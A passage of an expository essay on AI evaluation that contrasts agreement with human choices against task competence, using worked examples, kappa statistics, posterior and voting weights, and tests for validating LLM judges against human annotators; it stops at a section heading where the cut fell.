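# Predicting human choices and task competence in AI evaluation

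## Matching a person's choice and getting the task right

AI evaluation measures what a system can do, usually with a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, such as exam questions, chess positions or patient records, and a rule for scoring the system's answers. Researchers use the scores to decide which changes to a model count as improvements, and people outside the field take them as a sign of what current models are good for.

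Evaluators can score a system by checking its answers against the facts (whether the move won, the proof holds, or the patient had the disease) or against a person's answers on the same items. Human answers are often easier to get than the facts. The two scores are nearly equal when people are almost always right, but they can differ when people make mistakes, sometimes so much that the system that better matches human answers is worse at the task.

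### The vocabulary

The *task* is what somebody wants done, such as winning the game or finding the disease. The *criterion* is the fact or outcome that makes an answer right, such as a proof being valid or later tests confirming a diagnosis. *Task competence* is how often or how well a system accomplishes the task, measured against the criterion. *Agreement* is how often the system's choice matches a person's choice on the same item, whether or not the person was right. A *shared error* is an item on which the system and the person give the same wrong answer. It counts toward agreement but against task competence.

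The *answer key* is the set of recorded labels that an evaluation uses to score a system. A key may record the criterion or what people chose, and the resulting percentage is usually called "accuracy" in both cases. The labels can also come from another model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automatic grading, reports accuracies against labels from the language model Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which matched human labels on an average of 97.5% of 3,212 samples.

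An answer key made from human choices contains human mistakes. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a check of 60 records in which a person and a language model had each labelled the permissions that an AI agent should have. They disagreed on 20 records. Reviewers attributed 10 of these disagreements to human error and 8 to model error, and considered 2 ambiguous. The sample is small, and the review is itself a judgement, not an observed outcome. But scoring the model against the original human labels would have marked it wrong on 10 records where the reviewers thought it was right.

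### The solver and the mimic

In a hypothetical test, a human answers 100 items, each with one right and one wrong option, and gets 80 right. Two hypothetical systems answer the same items: a solver, which is usually right, and a mimic, which usually gives the same answer as the human.

| Solver | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| System wrong | 4 | 1 | 5 |
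| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

| Mimic | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| System wrong | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Competence is the total of the top row, which is 95 for the solver and 74 for the mimic. Agreement is the sum of the cell where both are right and the cell where both are wrong, because with only two options, two wrong answers must be the same. Agreement is therefore 76 + 1 = 77 for the solver and 72 + 18 = 90 for the mimic. The solver leads by 21 items on competence, but the mimic leads by 13 on agreement.

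The two scores differ only because of the 20 items that the human got wrong. An item that both got right adds one to each score, and an item that only the human got right adds nothing to either. Agreement minus competence therefore equals the number of shared errors minus the number of items that only the system got right. This difference is 1 − 19 = −18 for the solver and 18 − 2 = 16 for the mimic. A system that got all 100 items right would match this human on exactly 80 and score ten points lower than the mimic on agreement.

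### Putting a number on agreement

Percent agreement is the share of choices that match, 77% and 90% here. Its weakness is that it includes matches that would happen by chance. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a medical panel that judged whether a set of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases, but two members who each said "appropriate" at random 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.

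Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates $P_e$ by multiplying the share of items the first rater put in each category by the share the second rater put there, then adding the products. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

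Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how AI agents do on problems with checkable answers, two human annotators marked which of 17 kinds of error occurred in the agents' attempts. They agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, but their kappa was only 0.472. These figures imply chance agreement of about 75%, as expected if each annotator left most of the 17 kinds unmarked.

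The categories need not be the options themselves. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared image-recognition networks with people by sorting every answer into "right" or "wrong" and computing kappa on that, a measure they call error consistency. For the mimic, chance agreement is 0.74 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.20 = 0.644, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.72. For the solver, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. That is precisely its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0. (On the options themselves, if each party picked each option half the time, the kappas would be 0.54 for the solver and 0.80 for the mimic. The order stays the same.)

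The statistic is working as intended when it gives the better system a zero. Geirhos and colleagues built their measure to find out whether two observers approach a problem in the same way, and the solver's mistakes are unrelated to the human's. Kappa corrects an agreement score for chance but not for the human's mistakes.

With more than two options, two parties can both be wrong and still disagree. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, imagine two image classifiers of nearly equal accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats while the other mistakes them for books. Error consistency does not distinguish between giving the same wrong answer and giving different ones. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a second kappa, computed only on items that both got wrong, that measures how often the two wrong answers match. Here, "shared errors"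 means only these matching wrong answers.

Some systems give a probability for each option instead of a single choice, and the usual measure for them is predictive likelihood. If $p_i$ is the probability the system gave to the option the person chose on item $i$, the score is the average negative log-likelihood over all $n$ items, $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p_i$. Lower scores are better, and a system that gives 50% to each of two options scores 0.69.

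Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Centaur* to evaluate a model of human behaviour. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B further on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. On participants kept out of the training, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the response the person made, compared with about 56% for Llama.

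The solver can do worse on likelihood than on percent agreement. If it gives 95% to its own answer on every item, which is how often it is right, its score as a predictor of the human is 0.73. That is worse than the coin-tosser's 0.69, because the solver was confident on each of the 23 items where the human chose differently. A mimic that gives 90% to its answers scores 0.33. Training a model to lower this score fits its weights, the numbers that set how much each cue counts, to what people chose, including their mistakes.

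### Construct validity

An evaluator who reports agreement as competence is using a *proxy*, a quantity measured in place of the one of interest because it is easier to obtain. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality and intelligence tests. To address it, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the concept of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. Construct validity becomes a pressing concern when no single measure fully defines that quality.

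Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report AI benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, whereas users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on one set of mathematics questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with a team of 29 experts and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. That count is generous because it includes any article that argued for validity, however weakly.

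Whether a score is valid evidence depends on the claim it is used to support as well as on the number itself. A score of 90 is good evidence that the mimic can predict this human's choices, but it is misleading as evidence that the mimic can do the task.

This confusion occurs in real research. Researchers who build checkers for "faithfulness", meaning whether a generated text is true to its source, commonly rank the checkers by how well they agree with a human verdict on the whole text. By the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes the text unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (2026) presents evidence that people's verdicts match the average of sentence-by-sentence judgements better than they match the lowest one. Using sentence judgements from five language models on four benchmarks, it found that the average was the better match for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of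 the five on the other two. Where this pattern holds, a checker that overlooks a single unsupported sentence, as people do, can outrank one that enforces the definition.

### Where the criterion comes from

The choice of score matters more for some kinds of task than for others. In some tasks, the criterion for success does not depend on people's judgments. Spectators' opinions of the moves do not affect who wins a chess game, and a proof either checks or fails to check. The example of the solver and the mimic involves a task of this kind. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing machines with people much more closely than is now usual, but they make an exception for such tasks. They write that reproducing human error patterns may be counterproductive in theorem proving, program synthesis and protein structure prediction.

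For other tasks, people dispute the criterion or can't observe it until much later. Reviewers differ over what makes a scientific paper good, for example, and its influence may take years to show. People can then disagree so much that it is unclear what a system should match. In the pilot study in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human raters labelling research questions gave the same label only 41–44% of the time (kappa 0.17). Two leading language models from different companies gave identical labels on 67 of 90 items (kappa 0.60). The models' agreement doesn't prove they were right, and the human raters disagreed too much to provide a settled answer to check them against.

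Cronbach and Meehl had a similar worry about psychiatrists' ratings. Suppose a researcher checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's rating, and the psychiatrist called a patient rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. The rating may then be no better a measure of the trait than the test is. They also describe how a human judgement can serve as the first criterion and later lose that position. People checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold until thermometers proved more regular than touch. Psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with schoolteachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote, if a pupil's high score contradicted the opinions of three teachers, the tester would look for what had distorted the teachers' judgement.

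In some tasks, the human choice is itself the criterion. If the task is to predict which film a person will pick tonight, the right answer is the film they pick, even if it is a poor one. Agreement and competence are then the same quantity, and the system and the person cannot share an error. A lack of skill can even count in a system's favour. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a study in which people had to predict the moves of other people and of an artificial agent. Centaur predicted the human moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%. The researchers took the lower figure as a sign of success because the people in the original study had also struggled to predict the artificial agent.

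An answer key can differ from the answers people actually give. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer items from nine benchmarks on subjects such as moral permissibility, irony and social support, each item with a single official answer. Participants matched the official answer 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time on the social-support items, where guessing would have given 50%. For questions of taste or morals with no independent standard, they want evaluators to compare a system with the full distribution of human responses, which a key with one label per item cannot record.

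### Four positions on the human yardstick

Some researchers treat agreement with people as the standard, and accept an AI judge (a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models) once it matches human annotators about as well as they match one another. In *AlphaDiana*, agreement was 88.0% between the model and the annotators and 86.8% among the annotators. Others treat predicting people as a separate skill, worth measuring whether or not the people were right. A third group would score systems on outcomes wherever outcomes exist and keep human choices out of the answer key. A fourth group takes agreement as evidence about competence but thinks that evidence needs correcting. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) similarly ask economists to tie AI-generated measurements to explicit, observable criteria and to estimate the errors from a sample of checked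 cases.

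## What a weight fitted to human choices measures

A system that combines several models, judges or cues gives each one a weight. Designers often set the weights with human data, so that whatever predicted people's choices well counts for more. A weight set this way measures fit to those choices. It measures competence only if a further assumption links the choices to the criterion for competence, and which assumption is needed depends on how the weight works.

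### Posterior weights

A Bayesian mixture starts with several candidate models and a prior weight for each. After every observation it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model had given to what then happened, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. If the observations are a person's choices $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the posterior weight of model $m$ is

$$w(m \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto w(m) \prod_{i=1}^{n} m(a_i)$$

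where $m(a_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice on item $i$. The right answer appears nowhere in this formula.

Suppose the solver and the mimic are the two candidates, with equal priors. Each gives its own answer a probability equal to its match rate, 0.77 for the solver and 0.90 for the mimic, which is the constant that suits it best. After the 100 items, the odds in favour of the mimic are

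$$\frac{0.90^{90} \times 0.10^{10}}{0.77^{77} \times 0.23^{23}} \approx 2 \times 10^{9}$$

The odds are two billion to one in favour of a system that is right on 74 items over one that is right on 95. More data makes this worse, because each item multiplies the odds by about 1.24 on average. With the same update rule and items but the criterion as the answer key, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.74, and the odds are about 18 quadrillion to one in favour of the solver.

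The stated goal of imitation learning is to fit a person's behaviour. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses a system that learns to act as a human "demonstrator" would, in a world that never resets. The system updates the weights on its models by the rule above, using only the demonstrator's actions, and keeps a shortlist of the models with the most weight. It chooses each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives that action. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the system asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability.

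If the solver and the mimic were both on the shortlist and disagreed, the imitator would give the mimic's answer with probability 0.23 and the solver's with probability 0.10, and would ask the human the remaining 67% of the time. Asking is a sensible precaution against mispredicting the human, but it doesn't guard against the human's own mistakes, because the human answers the query.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's while its queries become rarer. They also bound the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. These results are useful for safety if the demonstrator rarely causes disasters, but they concern only closeness to the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator gets a fifth of the items wrong, the imitator will converge to the same error rate.

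The proofs also require the true demonstrator to be one of the candidate models, which the researchers count among the main weaknesses of their results. The running example doesn't meet this requirement, since neither system is an exact model of the human. Even if an exact model were added, we couldn't infer competence from posterior weight, because that model would end up with more weight than either system but be right on only 80 items, 15 fewer than the solver.

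The paper's toy example shows a case where imitating human choices works. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if it becomes clear that the recommendations don't follow their tastes. An imitator takes over most of her work. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Imitating the agent kept the clients happy because the example stipulates that she always reads their tastes correctly.

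### Voting weights

Weights on votes can measure competence if the right number goes into them. Take two options that are equally likely beforehand, with equal costs for either mistake. Voter $k$ is right with probability $p_k$, and, given the right answer, the voters err independently of one another. A vote for an option then multiplies the odds in its favour by $p_k/(1-p_k)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best rule gives each voter the weight

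$$w_k = \ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

and picks the option with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied people who share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the correct course of action; Shapley and Grofman gave the same rule in 1984. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, extends it to inputs other than votes, such as degrees of belief.

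In this rule $p$ is accuracy. Putting agreement in its place reverses the order:

| Voter | Weight from accuracy | Weight from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Mimic | 1.05 | 2.20 |

When the two members of a panel disagree, the panel gives the answer of the member with the larger weight. It is therefore right on 95 items with the first set of weights and on 74 with the second.

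Using agreement with the human in place of accuracy can even give a weight the wrong sign. Li (2026) notes in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the rule gives it a negative weight and so reverses its votes. Li takes $p$ from benchmark labels that record the correct answer, so the reversal is warranted there. But on a class of two-option items where the human is right only 40% of the time, a system that is never wrong agrees with the human on 40% of them. Putting that agreement rate in the formula gives the system a weight of −0.41, so the rule reverses every one of its correct votes.

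AI judges are nonetheless often weighted by their agreement with humans. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled panels from ten language models to grade summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. For each judge, they trained a predictor to estimate the probability that the judge's score would fall within a set tolerance of a human expert's score. They call this probability the judge's "reliability". For each text, the system selects the judges with the highest reliability and averages their scores, weighted by reliability. The researchers used correlation with human scores both to choose the panel size and tolerances and to test the final system, which did better than single judges and fixed panels.

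That is good evidence that the panel can stand in for these experts. But no judge could gain weight by being right where an expert was wrong. Using overall match rates as reliabilities, this scheme would give the solver 46% of the weight and the mimic 54%. Using accuracy instead, it would give the solver 56% and the mimic 44%.

Even correct values of $p$ are not enough if the voters make the same mistakes. Three identical copies of the mimic have a combined accuracy weight of 3.14 and outvote the solver, although three copies hold no more information than one. Real panels have a milder form of this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators. Kohli estimated the number of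 independent votes that the panel was worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. All nine judges departed from the key on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have done so on fewer than one. Some of those 51 may be the crowd's mistakes. Kohli concedes that on divisive items the majority label may be a plurality preference and not a correct answer. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the panel was also worth about two votes on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses with fixed correct choices.

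Weighting the judges by how often they matched the key raised the panel's score on the sentence pairs only from 72.0% to 72.2% and left it unchanged on three other datasets. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Kohli attributes the small gain to correlated errors, but the weights were also nearly equal. The judges matched the key on between 64.4% and 71.8% of the sentence pairs, so any five outweighed the other four, and the weights could change the result only on the 11 items where the vote was tied.

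A judge's own match rate is also a poor guide to what it adds to a panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, took small panels of the best-matching judges and replaced at most two members. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th individually, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. The panels' match with the key still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the top judges had largely duplicated one another. A panel's value also depends on the target. Their 32 judges were worth about two votes when the key was a single label per item, but between 2.3 and 3.8 human annotators when the aim was to reproduce the full spread of human labels.

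Some methods use no human labels. The one in *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates the quality of the responses and the weights of the judges together, from the judges' comparisons alone. Each weight measures how well a judge fits the ranking implied by the panel's own comparisons, so judges who share a mistake can raise one another's weights. Whether such weights track competence again depends on whether the judges' errors are independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports simulations with six judges whose errors were independent by design. Weights estimated from the votes alone beat a simple majority when the judges differed in quality. Kohli tried an estimator of the same family on the nine real judges. It scored 70.7% on the sentence pairs, below the simple majority's 72.0%.

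### Weights on cues

A regression predicts an outcome by multiplying each cue, such as a test score, by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers can fit the weights to what happened or to what a judge said would happen. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did the latter with clinical psychologists' ratings of patients, and no diagnosis entered the fit. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, brought together five studies that allow a comparison of several kinds of weights. The figures are correlations between the predictions and the criterion:

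| What was predicted | Judges themselves | Weights fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
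| Assigned value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The last column shows how well the criterion-fitted weights predicted cases that were not used to fit them. For the random weights, Dawes and his collaborator Corrigan put all cues on a common scale and randomized only the size of each weight. They chose its sign by common sense, so that better test scores, for example, counted in a student's favour.

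The weights fitted to the judges beat the judges in all five studies. The sizes of those weights contributed little or nothing, because the random weights did about as well overall and equal weights beat the fitted ones every time. The result is therefore not good evidence that the regression had extracted the judges' expertise and left out their inconsistency. The judges did know which cues mattered and in which direction. Dawes cites a study in which doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did.

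Dawes attributes the success of crude weights to a "flat maximum", meaning that near the best weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the predictions. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still correlate at 0.80. Weights fitted to a judge can therefore predict well even if the judge's priorities are wrong, so their success is weak evidence that the priorities are right.

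Equal weights did better than weights fitted to the criterion in three of the four studies with a figure in the last column. Dawes says that fitted weights need perhaps 15 or 20 observations per cue before they do better than equal ones on new cases. These results favour equal weights over weights fitted to a judge when there are too few observed outcomes, or none, provided that someone knows the right sign for each weight.

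### When fit is evidence of competence

If the human choice is itself the standard for competence, fit and competence are the same thing. For other tasks, inferring competence from fit is safest when the human is rarely wrong. Agreement and competence can differ only on items the human got wrong, so a lead in agreement guarantees a lead in competence if it is more than twice the share of those items. The mimic's lead of 13 points is well below the 40 needed when the human errs on 20% of items, but a lead of 5 points would be enough if the human erred on only 2%. This test requires the match rates themselves, because posterior odds become enormous with enough items, however small the lead is.

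A less accurate human will also serve if the system's errors are unrelated to the human's. Let $h$ be the human's accuracy and $c$ the system's, and suppose that the system is right equally often on the items the human got right and on those the human got wrong. With two options, agreement is then

$$A = ch + (1-c)(1-h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{A - (1-h)}{2h - 1}$$

As long as $h$ is above one half, more agreement means more competence. For the solver the formula gives (0.77 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.95, which is correct. For the mimic it gives 1.17, which is impossible. Under the formula's assumption, no system can agree with the human more often than the human is right. The mimic agrees 90% of the time with a human who is right 80% of the time, so it must share some of the human's errors. A possible value for $c$ does not rule out shared errors, because a system can share many of the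 human's errors and still agree with the human less than 80% of the time.

An accuracy recovered this way can go into the voting formula, but the formula still assumes that the panel members err independently. Estimating $h$ also requires a sample of items with a known criterion. An evaluator who has that sample can also run the systems on it and measure directly how often each is right when the human is wrong.

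## The case for human agreement as the standard

For many tasks, evaluators have no items with a known criterion. No later event settles whether a summary reads well or whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed teenager was supportive, so they usually collect human judgements and use them as the answer key. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) explains this practice by contrast with code and mathematics. A program runs or fails, but human judgement defines the correct label for the quality of a response.

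The argument for this practice starts from how researchers validated labels before AI judges existed. They hired several annotators and used the labels if the annotators agreed well above chance. Annotators who work separately and still agree are probably responding to something real in the items, so their labels carry information about it even though each annotator makes mistakes. If a language model agrees with the annotators as well as they agree with one another, it has passed the only test they had to pass. A researcher who would have accepted labels from one more annotator then has little reason to refuse the model's, which cost much less.

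This argument holds even if experts are sometimes wrong, as long as they are the best authority available and the model's labels are about as accurate as theirs. Anyone who objects that the experts may be wrong has to name a better source, and for tasks like these there often isn't one.

### How evaluators validate a judge

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two projects from 2023, helped to establish AI judges. MT-Bench compares conversations between a user and different language models, and Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors choose between replies from two unnamed models. According to *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), this work showed that strong judges can approximate human preferences in general chat and exposed biases related to the order and length of the answers.

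The usual validation of a judge has four steps:

1. Several people, often three to five, label the same items separately.
2. The evaluator calculates how often two of them agree. This figure becomes the "ceiling", on the reasoning that nobody can expect a model to agree with people more than they agree among themselves.
3. The evaluator merges the labels into one per item, by majority vote or by averaging.
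4. The evaluator scores the model against the merged labels. If the score reaches the ceiling, the model counts as equal to a human annotator.

Han and colleagues at Nvidia tested 54 judges more strictly. Every judge and three trained annotators compared 1,994 language model answers, to questions from six datasets, with reference answers and scored each 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge first had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the average human score, and 36 did. But correlation ignores a constant bias. Han and colleagues describe a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low and still correlates at 0.95, although its kappa is only 0.45. In a second step, they therefore calculated each judge's kappa with each human separately and compared it with the humans' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801.

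Of the 54 judges, 27 reached the top tier. Han and colleagues classed 23 of these as "human-like", meaning within one standard deviation of the human average, and the other four as "super-consistent", meaning more than one standard deviation above it. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, had a kappa of 0.813. Judges could reach the tier with a kappa below the 0.801 baseline, and only five of the 20 highest-ranked judges exceeded it. A judge with a kappa of 0.780 was rated almost exactly average, because the human average used in this step was different for each judge.

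The reference answers also made agreement easier to reach, because humans and judges were checking answers against the same text. Their high agreement is therefore weak evidence about tasks with no reference answer, which most need a human standard. Han and colleagues suggest that the four super-consistent judges were either more reliable or oversimplifying complex judgements, but they couldn't tell which from agreement alone.

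### Why the majority label flatters the model

The four-step procedure compares the model's agreement with a group's majority label to a ceiling measured as one person's agreement with another. Majority labels contain fewer random mistakes than one person's labels, so they are easier to match.

Suppose three raters each get 80% of two-option items right, like the human in the running example, and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of items. Their majority label is right on

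$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6\%$$

of items. A fourth rater with exactly the same skill would match that label on $0.8 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.104 \approx 74\%$ of items, and so appear to beat the human ceiling by six points. A system that is right on only 73% of items would reach the 68% ceiling and count as the raters' equal, although it is seven points worse than any of them.

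A system can also score above the supposed 68% ceiling. One that is always right would match the majority label on 89.6% of items and each individual rater on 80%.

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake. Each of the three original raters matches the majority label on 84% of items, because the rater's own vote helped decide that label. If the evaluator takes 84% as the human figure, the equally skilled fourth rater seems to fall ten points short.

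The same problem arises with ratings on a scale. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, cites an earlier collection in which 50 people rated the creativity of 11,075 drawings. Two raters' scores for the same drawing correlated at only 0.39. The combined score of eight raters had a reliability (its expected correlation with the combined score of eight other raters) of 0.84. If the raters are interchangeable, a ninth rater would correlate with that combined score at about $\sqrt{0.39 \times 0.84} \approx 0.57$. A model that correlated with the combined score at 0.50 would therefore do worse than a single human rater, even though 0.50 is higher than the 0.39 correlation between two raters.

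In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026) tested whether OpenAI's model o3 could replace people in deciding if a caption correctly described an image. Three annotators labelled 4,000 entries, and o3 labelled nearly all of them.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| o3 with the majority label | 0.65 |
| o3 with each annotator | 0.57–0.61 |
| Annotators with one another | 0.64–0.68 |

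o3 counts as a fourth annotator under the usual procedure because its score of 0.65 lies within the human range. It falls slightly short of all three human annotators when compared on equal terms. Beňová and colleagues conclude that o3 is close to an additional annotator but not interchangeable with one, and they used the human labels for their main experiments on this dataset.

A second test compared o3 with a single expert on 705 pairs from another dataset. Its kappa was 0.66, almost the same as on the first dataset, where it was compared with the majority. Its raw agreement was higher, at 88.8% compared with 82.6%, but most of the pairs were mismatches, and o3 rejected about a third of the pairs that the expert had accepted.

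### Leaving out one annotator at a time

Defenders of the human standard can accept all of this, because the flaw lies in the comparison and they have corrected it themselves. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model and each annotator with the same group of people. Their test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

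1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, measure how well the model's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and how well the absent annotator's label matches them.
2. Calculate $\rho_f$, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the absent annotator, and $\rho_h$, the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. Test statistically whether $\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
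4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance is generous enough that, given enough items, a model that trails the experts by 15 points on this measure will pass. Passing therefore means only that the model is good enough for its price, not that it is as good as a person.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts agreed with one another on 66% of comparisons. GPT-4o matched their majority label on 68%, so the usual procedure would have accepted the model. But in the basic version of the new test, no model, including GPT-4o, beat even one expert, despite the allowance of 0.2. On average, GPT-4o tied with or did better than the excluded expert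 on 77% of items.

This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Each comparison had labels from only about two experts, so the model was usually compared against one person. Calderon and colleagues also warn that inconsistent annotators make the test harder to pass, whatever the quality of the model. They consider this useful because a failure may reveal unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators. But a failure alone does not show whether the model or the annotators were at fault.

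A model may be able to stand in for an annotator on one question about an item but not on a related one. In a dataset of skin-lesion images, every model that could process images passed on colour features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In another dataset, annotators rated ten aspects of the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers. All six models tested passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other aspects.

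The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label all the items. Omar and colleagues, who include all three of its inventors, note that 11 of their 20 datasets don't meet this requirement. Their new test draws three human labels for each item and replaces one with the model's. It then compares agreement within the mixed panel with agreement within the all-human panel, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of raters. They repeat the draw many times on resampled items. The model passes if it increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10% in at least about 95% of the draws. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's must stay above 0.56.

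Across 18 models and these 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed, and 95 passed when each pairing used the best of five prompting methods. These rates are not high for models that researchers already use as annotators, and Omar and colleagues advise testing each task separately. In many passing cases, the mixed panel agreed more than the all-human panel had. Defenders can take this to mean that the model picks up what the annotators have in common more reliably than a typical annotator does.

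Omar and colleagues support that reading with simulations in which each item has a true label that the annotators see imperfectly. Their test was more reliable than the earlier tests at accepting models that were more accurate than the simulated annotators and rejecting those that were less accurate. The simulations show that the test works when people agree because they all perceive the truth, but they don't show how often real annotators agree for that reason.

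### How many raters are enough

All of these comparisons depend on how many people labelled each item. In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology asked how to balance the number of items against the number of raters per item when the total number of labels is fixed. They built a simulator and fitted it to five sets of human labels, including judgments of whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe.

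For each simulated item, the simulator sets a probability for every answer a rater might give. It draws the human labels and model A's answers from these probabilities, and model B's answers from the same probabilities mixed with random noise. A good evaluation should detect that A is better than B. Pandita and colleagues varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one scoring method, almost always with more than 10 raters per item.

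The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depends on what the score measures. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. But if the aim is only to check whether a model matches the majority vote, they found that adding items generally helps more than adding raters. Defenders of the usual procedure can therefore keep small panels if they label enough items. Similarly, the earlier *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. Reproducing the full range of human opinion requires more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results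 than fewer responses on more items.

Even these numbers may be too low, because real raters have individual tendencies, such as calling most comments toxic or hardly any. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these tendencies, the best number of raters per item for one scoring method rose from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data and from 40 to 100 on the chatbot-safety data.

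In their simulator, Pandita and colleagues define model A as better because it answers as people do. An evaluator can therefore use their figures to find how many labels it takes to detect which model answers more like the raters. Detecting which model is right more often is a separate problem, unless the raters' answers define what is right.

### Disagreement with the official labels

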